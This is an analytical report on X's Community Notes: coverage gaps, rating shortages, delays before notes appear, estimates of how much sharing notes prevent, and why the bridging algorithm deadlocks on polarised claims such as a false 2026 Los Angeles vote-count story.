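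The shortage of ratings is also worse for notes on claims that are hard to check. *The Laziness of the Crowd* (2026) examined notes on 1,816 posts and compared claims that people considered easy or hard to check. Notes on the hard claims were almost as long as the others, and nearly all cited a source. They failed mainly because they received fewer ratings, not because the ratings were worse. Adding raters would do little for these notes if the new raters also skipped hard-to-check claims.

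X's experiment with collaborative notes, which an AI system revises in response to contributors' feedback, had the same problem. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026) found that only 1.8% of them reached helpful status, compared with 9.0% of notes written by people. The median human-written note had 23 raters. The median collaborative note had five, and a note with so few raters is very unlikely to reach helpful status, whatever its quality.

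R Street projects that if raters evaluated all 7,040 under-rated AI notes, 6,193 more would appear, raising the share of AI notes shown from 18.0% to 37.7%. This assumes that under-rated notes would succeed as often as notes already rated "helpful" or "not helpful", which is almost nine times out of ten. The calculation leaves out the 15,459 notes that R Street regards as blocked by disagreement, so it effectively assumes that no under-rated note would be blocked in the same way.

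Including the under-rated notes changes the result considerably. Of the AI notes that were not under-rated and had a status, 26% were shown. If the under-rated notes were shown at the same rate, about 1,800 more would appear, and the share shown would rise to only about 24%. That estimate could be too high, since notes that nobody rates may be less useful than the rest.

Data on heavily rated notes suggest that extra raters would help only a little, and that most notes would still not appear. In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026), 20.9% of human-written notes with at least ten ratings were shown, compared with 28.8% of those with at least 50. Some of that increase may occur because a note that appears publicly is seen by more people who can rate it.

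### Do the missing notes deserve to appear?

A low share of shown notes is not a fault if the rest are wrong, redundant or unnecessary, as some certainly are. The Columbia Journalism Review (CJR) describes a proposed note claiming that an MSNBC clip of a crowd in Boston was from 2017. NewsGuard and the BBC confirmed that the clip was in fact from a protest that October. X never showed the note, but screenshots of it spread anyway, and Senator Ted Cruz repeated the claim in a post that he later deleted.

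Redundancy is easier to correct for, by counting posts instead of notes. A post with one successful note and four failed ones then counts as one labeled post. Even then, only 10.5% of posts with at least one note have a label.

It is harder to establish whether a post needed a note at all. In R Street's data, raters gave "note not needed" as a reason in 42% of the unfavourable ratings on human-written notes. Razuvayevskaya and colleagues found at least one such objection, in a rating or in a note, on 62% of noted posts. But X had published a note on 13.9% of the posts with an objection and on only 4.9% of the others, probably because prominent posts attract more objections and also more of the ratings that a note needs. A single objection is therefore poor evidence that a post needed no note.

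X's algorithm had rated only 4.0% of the notes in R Street's study "not helpful". It had reached no conclusion about the quality of most of the rest, so the low display rate isn't evidence of careful quality control.

Researchers who read the notes themselves found both kinds of failure. de la Fuente and colleagues reviewed the 25 proposed notes with the most ratings on the 2024 US election. They judged 11 to be accurate, necessary and in line with X's standards, so the objection holds for the other 14. But X had published only two of the 11. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that tracks online speech, looked at 283 misleading posts about the same election. Fortune (2024) reported that accurate notes were not shown to the public on 209 of them, or 74%. CCDH (2024) describes the 74% as the share of accurate notes that users never see, so it measures how often good notes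 fail to appear, not how many false posts have no label.

Both organisations made their own judgments of accuracy, and both chose a subject on which agreement is unusually difficult, so their results can't be applied to the hundreds of thousands of unresolved notes on other topics. For samples that begin with false posts, however, the quality of the failed notes doesn't matter. A reader who saw one of those posts without a label had no correction, whether the proposed notes were bad, the notes were good but deadlocked, or nobody had written one.

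## How long does a label take, and how many people have seen the post by then?

Razuvayevskaya and colleagues found a median delay of 15.3 hours between the publication of a misleading post on X and its first shown note. The mean was higher, at 65.7 hours, because a minority of notes were very slow. The researchers timed only notes from January 2023 to May 2025 whose status had locked as "helpful" or "not helpful", so these figures exclude unresolved notes.

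### Where the hours go

A label appears only after a contributor notices the post, somebody writes a note, enough people rate the note, and X's software calculates its score.

On average, most of the delay comes before anyone proposes a note. Notes that reached "Currently Rated Helpful" did so a median of 6.2 hours and a mean of 21.7 hours after a contributor proposed them. Subtracting that mean from the mean total delay leaves about 44 hours, or two-thirds of the average delay, for noticing the post and writing the note. This estimate is rough because one mean is per post and the other is per note. *Beyond the Crowd* (2025) reports a similar split for about 30,000 notes on health. The median time from the post to the first note was 10.4 hours, and the verdict took another 7.2 hours.

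X's data include the time a contributor submitted a note but not when that person first saw the post, so outsiders can't tell how much of the delay came from noticing the post and how much from writing the note. Because a note has at most 280 characters, much of the time before submission is probably spent waiting for someone to see the post and decide to act, though finding a source may take a while.

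Users can speed this up by requesting notes, but waiting for many requests takes time. X offers AI note writers several feeds of candidate posts. A post can enter the largest feed after a single weak signal, such as a user asking the chatbot Grok whether the post is true, and it moves to smaller feeds as more users ask for a note. According to Miller and colleagues, the smallest feed has the highest share of posts that will end up with a shown note, but posts take longest to reach it.

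R Street Institute has newer data on the later stages, from September 2025 to March 2026. Human-written notes that received a verdict took a median of 6.3 hours to get one, and AI-written notes took 6.0. A quarter of the human-written notes had a verdict within 2.8 hours, but a tenth took about 45 hours or more. The monthly median fell from about 7.5 hours at the start of the period to about 5 hours in early 2026.

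These times cover both "helpful" and "not helpful" verdicts, so they may differ from the time it takes for a note to be shown. They also stop at a note's first verdict, even if the note later lost it. R Street downloaded the data on 23 March 2026, before some slow notes from that month had a verdict, so the final month looks slightly faster than it was.

Notes written late also do worse afterwards. Razuvayevskaya and colleagues grouped notes into three-hour intervals by how long after the post they were written. Later groups took longer to reach "helpful" status (a rank correlation of 0.86, where 1 would mean that every group was slower than the one before) and reached it less often (−0.51). A likely reason is that few raters come across an old post. But late notes may also deal with claims that are harder to check, so the correlation doesn't prove that the same note would have succeeded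 if written sooner.

### Faster scoring

X has the most direct control over the last stage. It splits the calculation into a prescoring program and a final scoring program. According to X's *Open-source code*, it runs each as often as possible on the latest data.

X rebuilt the system to score notes sooner in a project called Lightning Notes. The company, quoted in Social Media Today, said notes had gone live as little as 14 minutes and 33 seconds after they were written, and 18 minutes and 20 seconds after the post itself. Before that, notes had generally taken an hour or more.

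Those are record times, not typical ones, but they show that a note can collect its ratings and get through the software in a quarter of an hour. If R Street's later data still have a median of five or six hours, most notes are held up by the wait for raters rather than by the software.

Under its current rules, X waits at least 30 minutes before displaying a note, so no note can match the record. X has given up some of the speed it gained.

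There is little sign that the full delay, from post to shown note, fell in the programme's first years as a worldwide service. De la Fuente and colleagues found a median of 15.6 hours between March 2024 and March 2025. They compare this with an earlier estimate of 14.3 hours for the year from December 2022 and suggest that the delay may have grown. A difference of 1.3 hours between two studies with different samples is weak evidence of an increase, but it doesn't suggest an improvement.

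### Why published delays range from hours to weeks

Other researchers have found slightly longer typical delays. *Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on social media* (Chuai, Pilarski and colleagues) reports a median of 18.1 hours for English-language posts. Germany's Institute for Democracy and Civil Society (2025) found 19 hours for German-language notes. DDIA reports a much longer delay, an average of 14 days.

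| Source | What the researchers timed | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Razuvayevskaya and colleagues | Post to first shown note | 15.3 hours | 65.7 hours |
| de la Fuente and colleagues | Post to shown note, English | 15.6 hours | – |
| Chuai, Pilarski and colleagues | Post to shown note, English | 18.1 hours | 61.4 hours |
| Institute for Democracy and Civil Society | Post to shown note, German | 19 hours | – |
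| Razuvayevskaya and colleagues | Note to "helpful" status | 6.2 hours | 21.7 hours |
| R Street Institute | Human-written note to first verdict | 6.3 hours | 20.4 hours |
| DDIA | Note to "definite" publication, 2025 | – | 14 days |

Most of the variation disappears when the figures use the same starting point and type of average. All four medians measured from the post are between 15 and 19 hours, and both medians measured from the note are a little over six. The means are three to four times as high as the medians. The median is the better measure of how long a typical labelled post waits.

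DDIA's figure of 14 days is the exception. DDIA describes it as the average time from submission until X publishes a note "in a definite way", and says it fell from more than 100 days in 2022. Fortune (2025) repeated it as the time a note takes to go live. DDIA most likely measured the time until a note's status locked, because X locks statuses two weeks after a note is created. X announced this rule in January 2023 and applied it retroactively, so many notes from 2022 would have waited months for their lock. If so, the fall to 14 days reflects the new rule rather than faster rating.

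All of these figures leave out notes that never got a verdict. If researchers counted those notes as still waiting, the median would have no finite value, because far fewer than half of all proposed notes ever appear. Averages can also rest on very few cases. De la Fuente and colleagues report that labels on false posts about Hurricanes Helene and Milton took an average of 46 hours, but only five posts in that sample had a label.

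### What a label does to sharing

A note can reduce sharing only after it appears. Slaughter and colleagues, whose study Miller and colleagues cite, measured this reduction using detailed records of 40,074 posts for which contributors had proposed notes.

Nobody can observe how a labelled post would have spread without its label, so Slaughter and colleagues estimated this with synthetic control methods. These methods combine several unlabelled posts into a weighted average that closely tracks the labelled post until its label appears. If the labelled post then spreads less than the average, the difference is the estimated effect of the label.

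Reposts dropped by 45.7% after a note appeared, but by only 11.4% over the post's whole life, because most reposts came before the note.

Chuai, Pilarski and colleagues followed 237,677 posts from October 2022 to June 2024 and recorded reposts minute by minute for the first 36 hours. They paired each labelled post with an unlabelled one that had similar content and a similar author. They then used a difference-in-differences design, comparing the change in reposts after the label appeared with the change on the paired post over the same hours.

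This gave a larger drop of 62.0% in the 12 hours after a label appeared. The effect grew from 38.6% in the first hour to 68.2% in the twelfth. But over the full 36 hours, notes reduced reposts by only 15.3%. The reduction is somewhat larger, at 20%, when calculated from the average numbers of reposts (1,793 with notes and a predicted 2,239 without), probably because posts with many reposts count for more in that calculation.

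Neither team could assign notes at random, and they chose different comparison posts, which may explain part of the gap between 46% and 62%. Chuai, Pilarski and colleagues also had to leave out many posts that were labelled late. Their estimate uses about 20,500 of the 36,073 labelled posts, apparently because it needs 12 hours of data after the label and they had only 36 hours of data for each post. The 15.3% is therefore probably too high for labelled posts in general.

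Early labels prevent more reposts because more of the sharing is still to come and each label has a stronger effect on it. Labels that appeared four to eight hours after the post cut later reposts by 68.0%, compared with 46.1% for labels that appeared after 20 to 24 hours. The researchers estimated that total reposts would have fallen by 53.1% if every label had appeared two hours after the post. If every label had taken more than 24 hours, the estimated reduction would not have been statistically significant.

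**Deleted posts.** Notes also lead some users to delete their posts, which stops them from spreading further. Chuai, Pilarski and colleagues compared posts whose notes scored just above the display threshold of 0.40 with posts whose notes fell just short. The two groups should be almost the same apart from the label. Labelled posts had 103% higher odds of being deleted. X did not provide the time of deletion, so it is unclear how much sharing this prevented.

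### How much spread do notes prevent?

These results fit into a simple formula:

spread averted = coverage × share of spread still to come when the label appears × effect of the label

Coverage here is measured over misleading posts, not proposed notes. The effect is the percentage by which a label reduces the sharing that happens after the label appears. Because the three terms are multiplied, a low value for any one of them limits the result, even if the other two are high.

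The middle term is the hardest to estimate. In the data from Chuai, Pilarski and colleagues, labelled posts took an average of 6.25 hours to get half of the reposts they received in their first 36 hours. Only 13.5% of the notes that were shown appeared within the first 5.75 hours. Mohammadi and colleagues report that a post typically reaches 80% of its total audience within 15 hours.

Slaughter and colleagues' results allow a check. Every post in this calculation has a label, so coverage is 100%, and the reduction over a post's whole life should equal the middle term times the effect of the label. Dividing the first reduction by the second gives the share that was still to come:

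| Type of engagement | Reduction after the note | Reduction over the post's life | Implied share still to come |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reposts | 45.7% | 11.4% | 25% |
| Likes | 43.5% | 13.0% | 30% |
| Replies | 22.9% | 7.3% | 32% |
| Views | 14.0% | 5.7% | 41% |

For reposts, the result is close to the 20% from Mohammadi and colleagues. The same division for Chuai, Pilarski and colleagues (15.3% divided by 62.0%) also gives 25%, or 32% if the larger estimate of 20% replaces the 15.3%. The two teams disagree about how strongly a note affects sharing but roughly agree on how much sharing has already happened.

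The match is worse for views, which is what "audience" refers to. The implied share of views still to come is 41%, about twice the review's figure. This is possibly because the review's 20% describes a post 15 hours in, whereas the 41% is an average over many notes, including early ones that appeared before most of the views. The 41% is also approximate because it comes from dividing one average by another. By the time a label appears, about three-quarters of the reposts and roughly 60% to 80% of the views have already happened.

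To estimate the effect on all misleading posts, suppose that coverage is 10%, as in the hurricane sample. With a quarter of reposts still to come and a reduction of 46%, the formula gives:

0.10 × 0.25 × 0.46 = 0.0115

Notes would then prevent about 1.2% of all reposts of misleading posts. The next table shows how this share changes if the system labels posts faster or labels more of them. Halving the delay is assumed to leave 45% of reposts still to come when the label appears. That figure comes from a smooth curve on which half of the reposts remain after 6.25 hours and a quarter after 15.3 hours.

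| Scenario | Coverage | Share still to come | Effect of label | Reposts averted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current system | 10% | 25% | 46% | 1.2% |
| Half the delay | 10% | 45% | 46% | 2.1% |
| Twice the coverage | 20% | 25% | 46% | 2.3% |
| Both | 20% | 45% | 46% | 4.1% |
| Instant labels, current coverage | 10% | 100% | 46% | 4.6% |
| Current delay, every post labelled | 100% | 25% | 46% | 11.5% |

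Halving the delay helps almost as much as doubling the coverage. It may help more, because the table uses a fixed effect of 46%, although early notes have a stronger effect than late ones. But even if all notes appeared instantly, they would prevent less than 5% of reposts as long as nine out of ten misleading posts never got one.

The formula treats all posts as equally popular, which probably makes notes look less useful than they are. In the data from Chuai, Pilarski and colleagues, the median labelled post had 432 reposts, compared with 258 for posts that had only unsuccessful notes. If a system labels 10% of misleading posts, those posts may therefore account for more than 10% of the total spread. The formula also leaves out deleted posts and any effect on what readers believe. But 10% may be too high for some subjects, such as the 2026 midterms.

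### Fact-checkers and repeated claims

Professional fact-checkers are not obviously faster. Razuvayevskaya and colleagues cite research in which fact-checkers took up to four days on average, and conclude that the delay for notes is comparable, based on a mean of 65.7 hours (2.7 days). The median note took only 15.3 hours, but a fair comparison would need the median for fact-checkers too. Zhao and Naaman compared the two approaches directly and, according to Miller and colleagues, found that crowds were faster.

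Researchers have found that crowds tend to build on professional fact-checks when writing notes on common subjects of misinformation, so the delay before a note appears may include the time the fact-checker took.

Meta's platforms also save time by automatically applying fact-checkers' labels to copies of a labeled post. The first post may wait days for its label, but a later copy can get one immediately. Similarly, a note on X about an image or video can appear on other posts that contain it.

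In *Community Notes Across Platforms*, Arora, Aouidef and Goel (2026) tested whether this could work for written claims, even on a different social network. They took 340 claims from posts on X in the last week of May 2026 that eventually received a shown note. They searched for the same claims on Bluesky and checked 11,900 possible matches by hand.

They found 916 posts on Bluesky to which the notes applied, covering 140 of the 340 claims. For 438 of these posts (47.8%), the note on X had already reached "helpful" status when the post appeared, so a label could have been attached from the start and all of the spread in the formula would have come after it. For the other 478 posts, the median wait for the note would have been about 12.5 hours. Nearly two-thirds of these could still have been labeled sooner after publication than the original post on X was.

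Reusing notes adds a source of error, because a person or program must decide whether an old note fits a new post. When Arora and colleagues automated the search, 72.6% of their software's matches were correct, so more than one in four labels would have been on the wrong post. The software also missed about 30% of the known matches. The study covered only English-language claims that did not depend on an image, a video or the author's identity. It also began with claims that already had a successful note, so reuse could shorten the wait for repeated claims but would not help with claims on which raters had never agreed.

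## Why does agreement fail on facts that can be checked?

For some claims, no note is ever shown, however much time raters have to reach agreement. These include claims anyone can check against public records, such as a false report about a vote count in Los Angeles in June 2026.

### The Los Angeles vote count

Los Angeles held a nonpartisan mayoral primary on 2 June. The leading candidates were Mayor Karen Bass, city councilmember Nithya Raman, and Spencer Pratt, a former reality TV star and the Republican favourite. At about 8:35 that evening, news sites that use the Associated Press's vote count displayed more than 24,000 new votes, none of them for Pratt. Posts on X soon presented screenshots of the update as proof of fraud.

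The cause was a lag in the AP's automated feed, according to the agency's explanation quoted in *No, Spencer Pratt didn't get zero votes* (McCullough, 2026). The feed read the county's new totals for one group of candidates, including Bass and Raman, exactly one minute before it read those for a second group, including Pratt. Together, the two updates added 21,870 votes for Pratt, 12,850 for Bass and 9,521 for Raman.

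Justin Grimmer, a Stanford political scientist who studies claims of election fraud, confirmed this independently. He downloaded the feed and found the second update 41 seconds after the first, according to the Miami Herald's *How a simple mix-up fueled false conspiracies about LA vote count* (2026). A county spokesperson said Pratt had received votes in every official update. Bill Essayli, the federal prosecutor for Los Angeles under the Trump administration, reviewed the county's records and also called the claim false, even though Trump was alleging fraud in the same election.

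DiResta examined X's data as of 10 June and found 60 notes on 29 posts that made the claim. The posts had about 25 million views in total. Fifty-one of the notes debunked the claim, citing sources such as the county's results page, but X had shown none of those notes. Most had plenty of ratings. NoteTracker, a university dashboard that separates under-rated notes from deadlocked ones, put nearly all of them under "No Consensus".

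Some of the other notes deserved to fail, including eight that supported the false claim. X's collaborative note tool initially confirmed that the screenshot matched what news sites had displayed, without checking whether the votes behind it were real. It later corrected the note.

DiResta chose this case because the notes had failed, so it doesn't show how often such failures happen. But it does rule out two common explanations, too little evidence and too few ratings, because there was enough of both.

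### Where agreement comes easily

Raters agree much more often on other subjects. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes*, analysed X's data up to March 2025. They left out notes with fewer than five ratings and notes arguing that a post needed no correction. Of the rest, X had shown 12.0%. They then used keywords to pick out American notes on four subjects:

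| Subject of the note | Share of notes shown |
|---|---|
| Scams, fraud and impersonation | 39.0% |
| Russia and Ukraine | 11.7% |
| US politics | 6.0% |
| Israel and Palestine | 5.5% |

Doctored images are also relatively easy to agree on. X showed 17.4% of notes whose writers reported a digitally altered photo or video, compared with 10.7% of notes whose writers reported an unverified claim presented as fact.

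The same pattern appeared around elections in four countries. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti compared notes on each election with all notes from the same weeks:

| Election | Election notes shown | All notes shown |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 2024 | 6.9% | 14.7% |
| United Kingdom, 2024 | 8.2% | 10.9% |
| France, 2024 | 12.8% | 16.8% |
| Germany, 2025 | 8.6% | 11.9% |

The second column includes the election notes, so the gap between elections and other subjects is wider than the table shows. But the keyword lists were broad (the British one included "tax" and "economy"), so the figures cover politics around election time, not only claims about voting.

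X seldom shows notes on posts by politicians or political campaigners on either side. Of the posts with proposed notes, X had shown a note on 2.6% of Elon Musk's and 0.1% of those from Kamala Harris's campaign, but on 33.1% of those from one well-known conspiracy account. These figures cover only posts that still existed in March 2025. Since people often delete a post after it gets a note, an account's figure may be low partly because it deletes more of its noted posts. Deletions don't affect the comparison of subjects, because X keeps the notes on deleted posts.

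The algorithm may also count some agreement as bridging when the raters had no reason to disagree. About 77% of all ratings concern political posts, so the rater factor mostly reflects political differences. If two people with opposite politics support the same football club and both approve of a note that criticises a rival club, the algorithm treats this as agreement between opponents, even though on this subject they are on the same side. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti suggest this may be one reason notes on non-political posts do better, but they could not test it.

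They tested whether the main line of disagreement is political outside the United States. For 13 countries, they estimated the politics of X accounts from which members of parliament the accounts followed. They then used the estimated political position of a post's author to predict whether notes on the post had a positive or negative note factor. Given one note of each kind, the prediction would order them correctly about 81% of the time on average, from 73% in Israel to 85% in Poland. In Japan and Brazil, the main line of disagreement also reflected attitudes to elites and institutions. The algorithm therefore finds roughly the divide its designers intended, and notes fail most often on subjects where people split along it.

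### Why raters reject accurate notes

According to Mohammadi and colleagues, a 2022 paper by Allen, Martel and Rand found that contributors to the Birdwatch pilot judged posts by political opponents more harshly and tended to rate opponents' notes as unhelpful. A contributor's party often predicted their judgement better than the content did.

Partisan contributors can be right about the posts they flag. The same researchers asked professional fact-checkers to assess 57 tweets that contributors had flagged as misleading. According to MIT Sloan, at least one fact-checker agreed in 86% of cases, although requiring only one to agree is a fairly lenient test. Later work by Martel and colleagues, also reviewed by Mohammadi and colleagues, found that contributors with strong political motives flagged twice as many posts as others, with no notable loss of quality. But the partisanship that motivates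 people to write notes also gives their opponents a reason to reject them.

Better evidence helps only to a limited extent. In the United States, X showed only 21.3% of notes that cited a professional fact-check, though that is well above average. Chuai and colleagues found that raters who usually rate like a note's author favoured that author's notes about equally whether the notes cited high-quality or low-quality sources.

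A source's neutrality may matter more to agreement than its quality. In *Request a Note*, ratings were more polarised for notes citing high-quality sources and less polarised for those citing politically unbiased ones. The findings in *References to unbiased sources increase the helpfulness of community fact-checks* are consistent with this. These are correlations, and writers may look for their best sources when they expect disagreement.

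### Does it help to hide party labels?

Juncosa, Mohammadi and colleagues (2026), in *The Benefit of Collective Intelligence in Community-Based Content Moderation*, tested how knowing a partner's party affects the work on a note. They recruited 432 Democrats and Republicans and asked each to write a note on a misleading political post. They then paired participants, some with a member of the same party and some with a member of the other, to write a joint version over chat. The researchers told participants their partner's party in only some of the pairs.

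Experts scored every note for helpfulness from 0 to 10. The average rose from 2.9 for individual notes to 3.4 for joint ones. The gain was 0.76 points when the partners did not know each other's party, but only 0.16 when they did. Another 1,610 people rated the notes, and both the Democrats and the Republicans among them saw an improvement only when the party labels had been hidden.

Hostility between parties cannot be the whole explanation, because the labels also reduced the gain for partners from the same party. Everyone wrote alone first, so some of the overall gain from teamwork may have come from having a second try. This does not affect the comparison between hidden and visible labels, because both groups worked in the same order.

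Mixed teams had an advantage only on posts by Republicans, where they improved their notes by 0.78 points, compared with 0.11 for all-Republican teams. On posts by Democrats, team composition made no clear difference.

The experiment tested writing rather than rating, so it offers only indirect evidence about deadlock. X already hides contributors' identities from each other, but raters can still see who wrote the post and tell which side a note about Pratt's votes helps. X could hardly hide either without making the note impossible to judge.

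### How disagreement becomes a veto

Like Mündges, DiResta argues that a faction committed to a false claim can in effect veto the correction. The scoring formula makes this possible even if the faction's members don't coordinate. In the simplified model used earlier for Notes A to D, a note with 90% approval on one side needs 50% on the other, so it fails if more than half of the second camp declines to call it helpful. DiResta does not break down the Los Angeles ratings by camp, but "No Consensus" is the result one would expect from such a split.

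The audience of a post can make the split worse, because people mostly rate notes on posts they come across. If a false claim circulates mainly among people who believe it, most of the people rating the correction will be hostile to it. Simulations in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* support this concern. The algorithm missed more helpful notes and showed more unhelpful ones when raters mostly rated notes from their own side, and it made fewer errors of both kinds when they mostly rated notes from the opposing side. DiResta mentions the problem but doubts that it explains the Los Angeles case, since the posts had millions of views and many people were disputing the claim.

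**Pressure to conform.** In September 2022, the programme began rewarding contributors whose ratings matched the final verdicts. *Auditing the Auditors* (Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared ratings from before and after the change. The smaller of the two camps shrank from 41.6% to 36.2% of raters, and its members moved closer to the centre. Among the 1,202 people active in both periods, the correlation between their ratings and how well their viewpoint matched the note's fell from 0.79 to 0.53. Controversial topics also received fewer notes than other topics after the change.

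Alimohammadi and colleagues think ratings became less partisan because raters in the minority had started to predict the verdict instead of giving their own opinion. This should make agreement easier, but if they are right, those raters' approval is weaker evidence that a note appeals to both sides. The change may also have had other causes, because Twitter changed owners and opened the programme to the world at about the same time. The new rule applied to everyone, so there was no unaffected group for comparison.

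### What a missing label means

If X labelled a random 10% of false posts, anyone could estimate the total by multiplying the number of labelled posts by ten. They could also estimate which subjects attract the most falsehoods. Neither estimate works when a note's chance of appearing depends on how divisive its subject is.

Suppose X has 1,000 false posts about scams and 1,000 about politics, and it labels 40% of the first group and 5% of the second. Someone who counted the 400 labels on scams and the 50 on politics would conclude that false posts about scams were eight times as common, although the two are equally common.

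The same problem affects someone reading a single post. Suppose that 20% of the posts on a subject are false and that X never labels a true one. The chance that an unlabelled post is false is then:

0.2 × (1 − coverage) / [0.2 × (1 − coverage) + 0.8]

Suppose a reader starts out thinking a post has a 20% chance of being false. If 40% of false posts get labels, the chance that an unlabelled post is false drops to 13%, so the lack of a label is modest evidence that the post is true. If only 5% get labels, the chance is 19.2%, almost the same as before. A reader who has learned from scam posts that X usually catches falsehoods will therefore put too much trust in unlabelled political posts.

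The gaps also depend on who is posting. In *Request a Note*, ratings were more polarised when the author had a verified account or many followers, and when the post made stronger claims. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti compared unverified accounts with accounts that Twitter had verified as being of public interest before its 2022 policy change. Among posts with proposed notes, again counting only those that still existed, X had shown a note on 9.7% of posts from the verified accounts and 14.0% of posts from the unverified ones. Labelled posts have more reposts on average than posts whose notes failed, so this difference does not mean that labels miss the most widely shared posts in general.

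Even within a single subject, notes can be a poor guide to which falsehoods matter. De la Fuente and colleagues sorted about 27,000 notes by subject and found that most notes on conspiracy theories dealt with fringe beliefs such as a flat earth or a faked moon landing. Posts denying election results or promoting the "Great Replacement", a conspiracy theory about immigration, were less likely to get a note, although they were more common and more politically important.

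*Request a Note* also reports that ratings of notes were less polarised when the post was more misleading. Raters therefore respond to the facts to some extent, even though partisan loyalty can outweigh them.

### What the strict rule protects

The main argument for requiring agreement is that shown notes are usually accurate. De la Fuente and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Allen and colleagues (not the Allen who studied partisan rating), which found that 97% of a sample of notes on COVID-19 vaccines were accurate. A system with many more errors might lose the trust of the people it is supposed to correct.

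The 97% does not show how much of this accuracy comes from the rule, because that also depends on how accurate the failed notes were. If contributors wrote mostly accurate notes on vaccines, a looser rule would have done nearly as well. In the Los Angeles case, 51 of the 60 notes the rule held back (85%) were accurate. Agreement doesn't guarantee good sources, either. De la Fuente and colleagues found dozens of references to Kremlin-affiliated propaganda sites in notes that raters had approved.

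People in both parties also trust notes. In *Community notes increase trust in fact-checking on social media*, Drolsbach, Solovev and Pröllochs (2024) showed 1,810 Americans a set of 36 posts. Some participants saw misleading posts with a bare warning attributed to either experts or the community, while others saw an explanatory note. People across the political spectrum trusted the notes more than the warnings.

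By comparing the two kinds of warning, Drolsbach and colleagues could separate the effect of the explanation from that of the crowd. They conclude that most of the extra trust came from the explanation. The experiment is therefore a good argument for telling readers why a post is misleading, but a weaker one for requiring opposing raters to agree. A written explanation from a professional fact-checker might earn similar trust.

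Trust could also depend on what X leaves unlabelled. De la Fuente and colleagues suspect that confidence in the programme would fall if notes appeared more often on controversial posts. If they are right, people trust the programme partly because it avoids the subjects on which they most distrust fact-checkers. The researchers did not test this by showing people more notes on divisive subjects.

The strongest argument for the rule is still the original one, that it prevents one side from taking control. Before the change in September 2022, 58.4% of raters in Alimohammadi and colleagues' data belonged to the larger camp, enough to win a simple majority vote whenever the two camps disagreed. The same voting method that corrected one false election claim might also have placed a false note on a true post.

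The bridging rule also makes unequal results easier to defend. Among US posts with proposed notes, X had shown a note on 12.9% of those by right-leaning users and 8.3% of those by left-leaning users. Deletions may explain part of the difference. Critics could blame the rest on a left-leaning crowd if a majority vote decided which notes appeared, but under bridging a note normally needs substantial support from the right as well.

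### What would a lower threshold change?

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti point out that X chooses what share of divisive posts goes unlabelled, because it sets the display threshold and the penalties in the model. A lower threshold would show accurate notes that a hostile camp had blocked, but it would also show inaccurate ones.

The simplified model shows roughly how quickly the requirement weakens. The table lists the minimum approval a note needs from the second side for each level of approval from the first. The last column lists the approval it needs from each side if both like it equally.

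| Display threshold | First side at 100% | First side at 90% | Both sides equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 (current) | 40% | 50% | 70% |
| 0.30 | 20% | 30% | 60% |
| 0.20 | 0% | 10% | 50% |

At a threshold of 0.30, a note could pass with the support of one side and a fifth of the other, and at 0.20 it could pass with no support from the other side, which defeats the purpose of bridging. X's separate limit on the note factor would still block some of these notes, depending on how far apart the raters are. A lower threshold would also let through notes that both sides consider mediocre.

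Simulation can help separate the effect of the threshold from errors in estimating a note's score. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* simulated notes and raters with known characteristics and ran X's algorithm on the resulting ratings. A note counted as helpful if its true scores met X's current criteria. In a small test in which 2,000 raters each rated all 2,000 notes, the algorithm missed only 1.3% of the helpful notes, and 7.0% of the notes it showed were unhelpful.

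The algorithm did much worse when notes had as few ratings as they do on X. Even with honest raters, it missed roughly 40% or more of the helpful notes, and over 80% if raters differed widely in leniency. The notes in this test also varied less in quality, so the number of ratings may not explain the whole difference. Still, X could probably recover many of the missed notes by collecting more ratings, without lowering its standards.

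More ratings would not help the Los Angeles notes meet X's criteria. A note that one camp firmly rejects fails those criteria even if the algorithm estimates its score perfectly, so the simulation would not count it as helpful. The 40% therefore excludes accurate notes that fail because they are divisive.

The harm from a lower threshold would depend heavily on the subject. In the simulation without polarisation, the notes the algorithm showed were on average only about 1% less helpful than a perfect selection. Most of its wrong choices were probably close to the threshold, so lowering it slightly might do little harm. But when the notes themselves were highly polarised, almost 80% of those shown were unhelpful even at the current threshold.

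Two sets of real notes indicate what X would let through if it dropped the requirement completely. If X had shown all 25 heavily rated US election notes that de la Fuente and colleagues reviewed, it would have added nine good notes, but 14 of the 25 (56%) did not meet the researchers' criteria. Of the 60 notes on the Los Angeles count, only nine (15%) did not debunk the claim. Both samples are small and concern prominent disputes, and a threshold of 0.30 would admit only some of these notes. But the difference between 56% and 15% suggests that no single error rate would hold for all political subjects.

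X could also change whose ratings count most. Alimohammadi and colleagues propose giving more weight to raters whose judgements are consistent after the model accounts for their viewpoint and leniency, even if they often disagree with the majority. Their method predicted held-out ratings better than X's algorithm and might let the system reach verdicts with fewer ratings. It would not resolve a deadlock by itself, because a rater who consistently rejects every correction from the other side would keep their influence.

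## Do labels stay up once they appear?

A displayed note can later lose the agreement it needs to stay up, because X keeps recalculating scores as new ratings come in. Chuai and colleagues found that of the 43,782 notes X displayed between late 2022 and mid-2024, 13,202 (30.2%) later disappeared. The share of labelled posts that lost every label was slightly lower, at 27.9%, because some posts had a second note that stayed up.

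The data end in July 2024. X has since introduced its waiting period before display, so the rate may be lower now.

### What display does to a note's ratings

Chuai and colleagues used an interrupted time series to study how displaying a note affects its ratings. They counted each note's ratings in 15-minute intervals, from four hours before it appeared to four hours after. They fitted one trend to the intervals before display and another to those after. If display made no difference, the second trend would continue the first. A jump between the two is the immediate effect of display. Each note is compared with itself, so fixed differences between notes, such as their subject, can't produce the jump.

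The number of ratings rose by 39.3% when a note appeared. The increase was 89.5% for notes that later disappeared and 17.3% for notes that stayed up.

However, X shows a note just after favourable ratings have raised its score, often while the post is attracting attention. That attention alone could bring in more ratings.

To see where the extra ratings came from, the researchers compared each rater's record with that of the note's author. A rater counted as similar if the two records matched more closely than those of an average pair of raters who had given a note the same rating, and as dissimilar if they matched less closely than those of an average pair who had given opposite ratings. Similar raters supplied 26.5% of the 1.4 million ratings in the eight-hour window, and dissimilar raters supplied 7.9%. The rest came from raters in between, whom the researchers call general raters.

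The table shows how display changed the number of "helpful" ratings minus the number of "not helpful" ratings in each 15-minute interval:

| Raters | All shown notes | Notes that disappeared | Notes that stayed up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar to the author | +0.148 | +0.298 | +0.087 |
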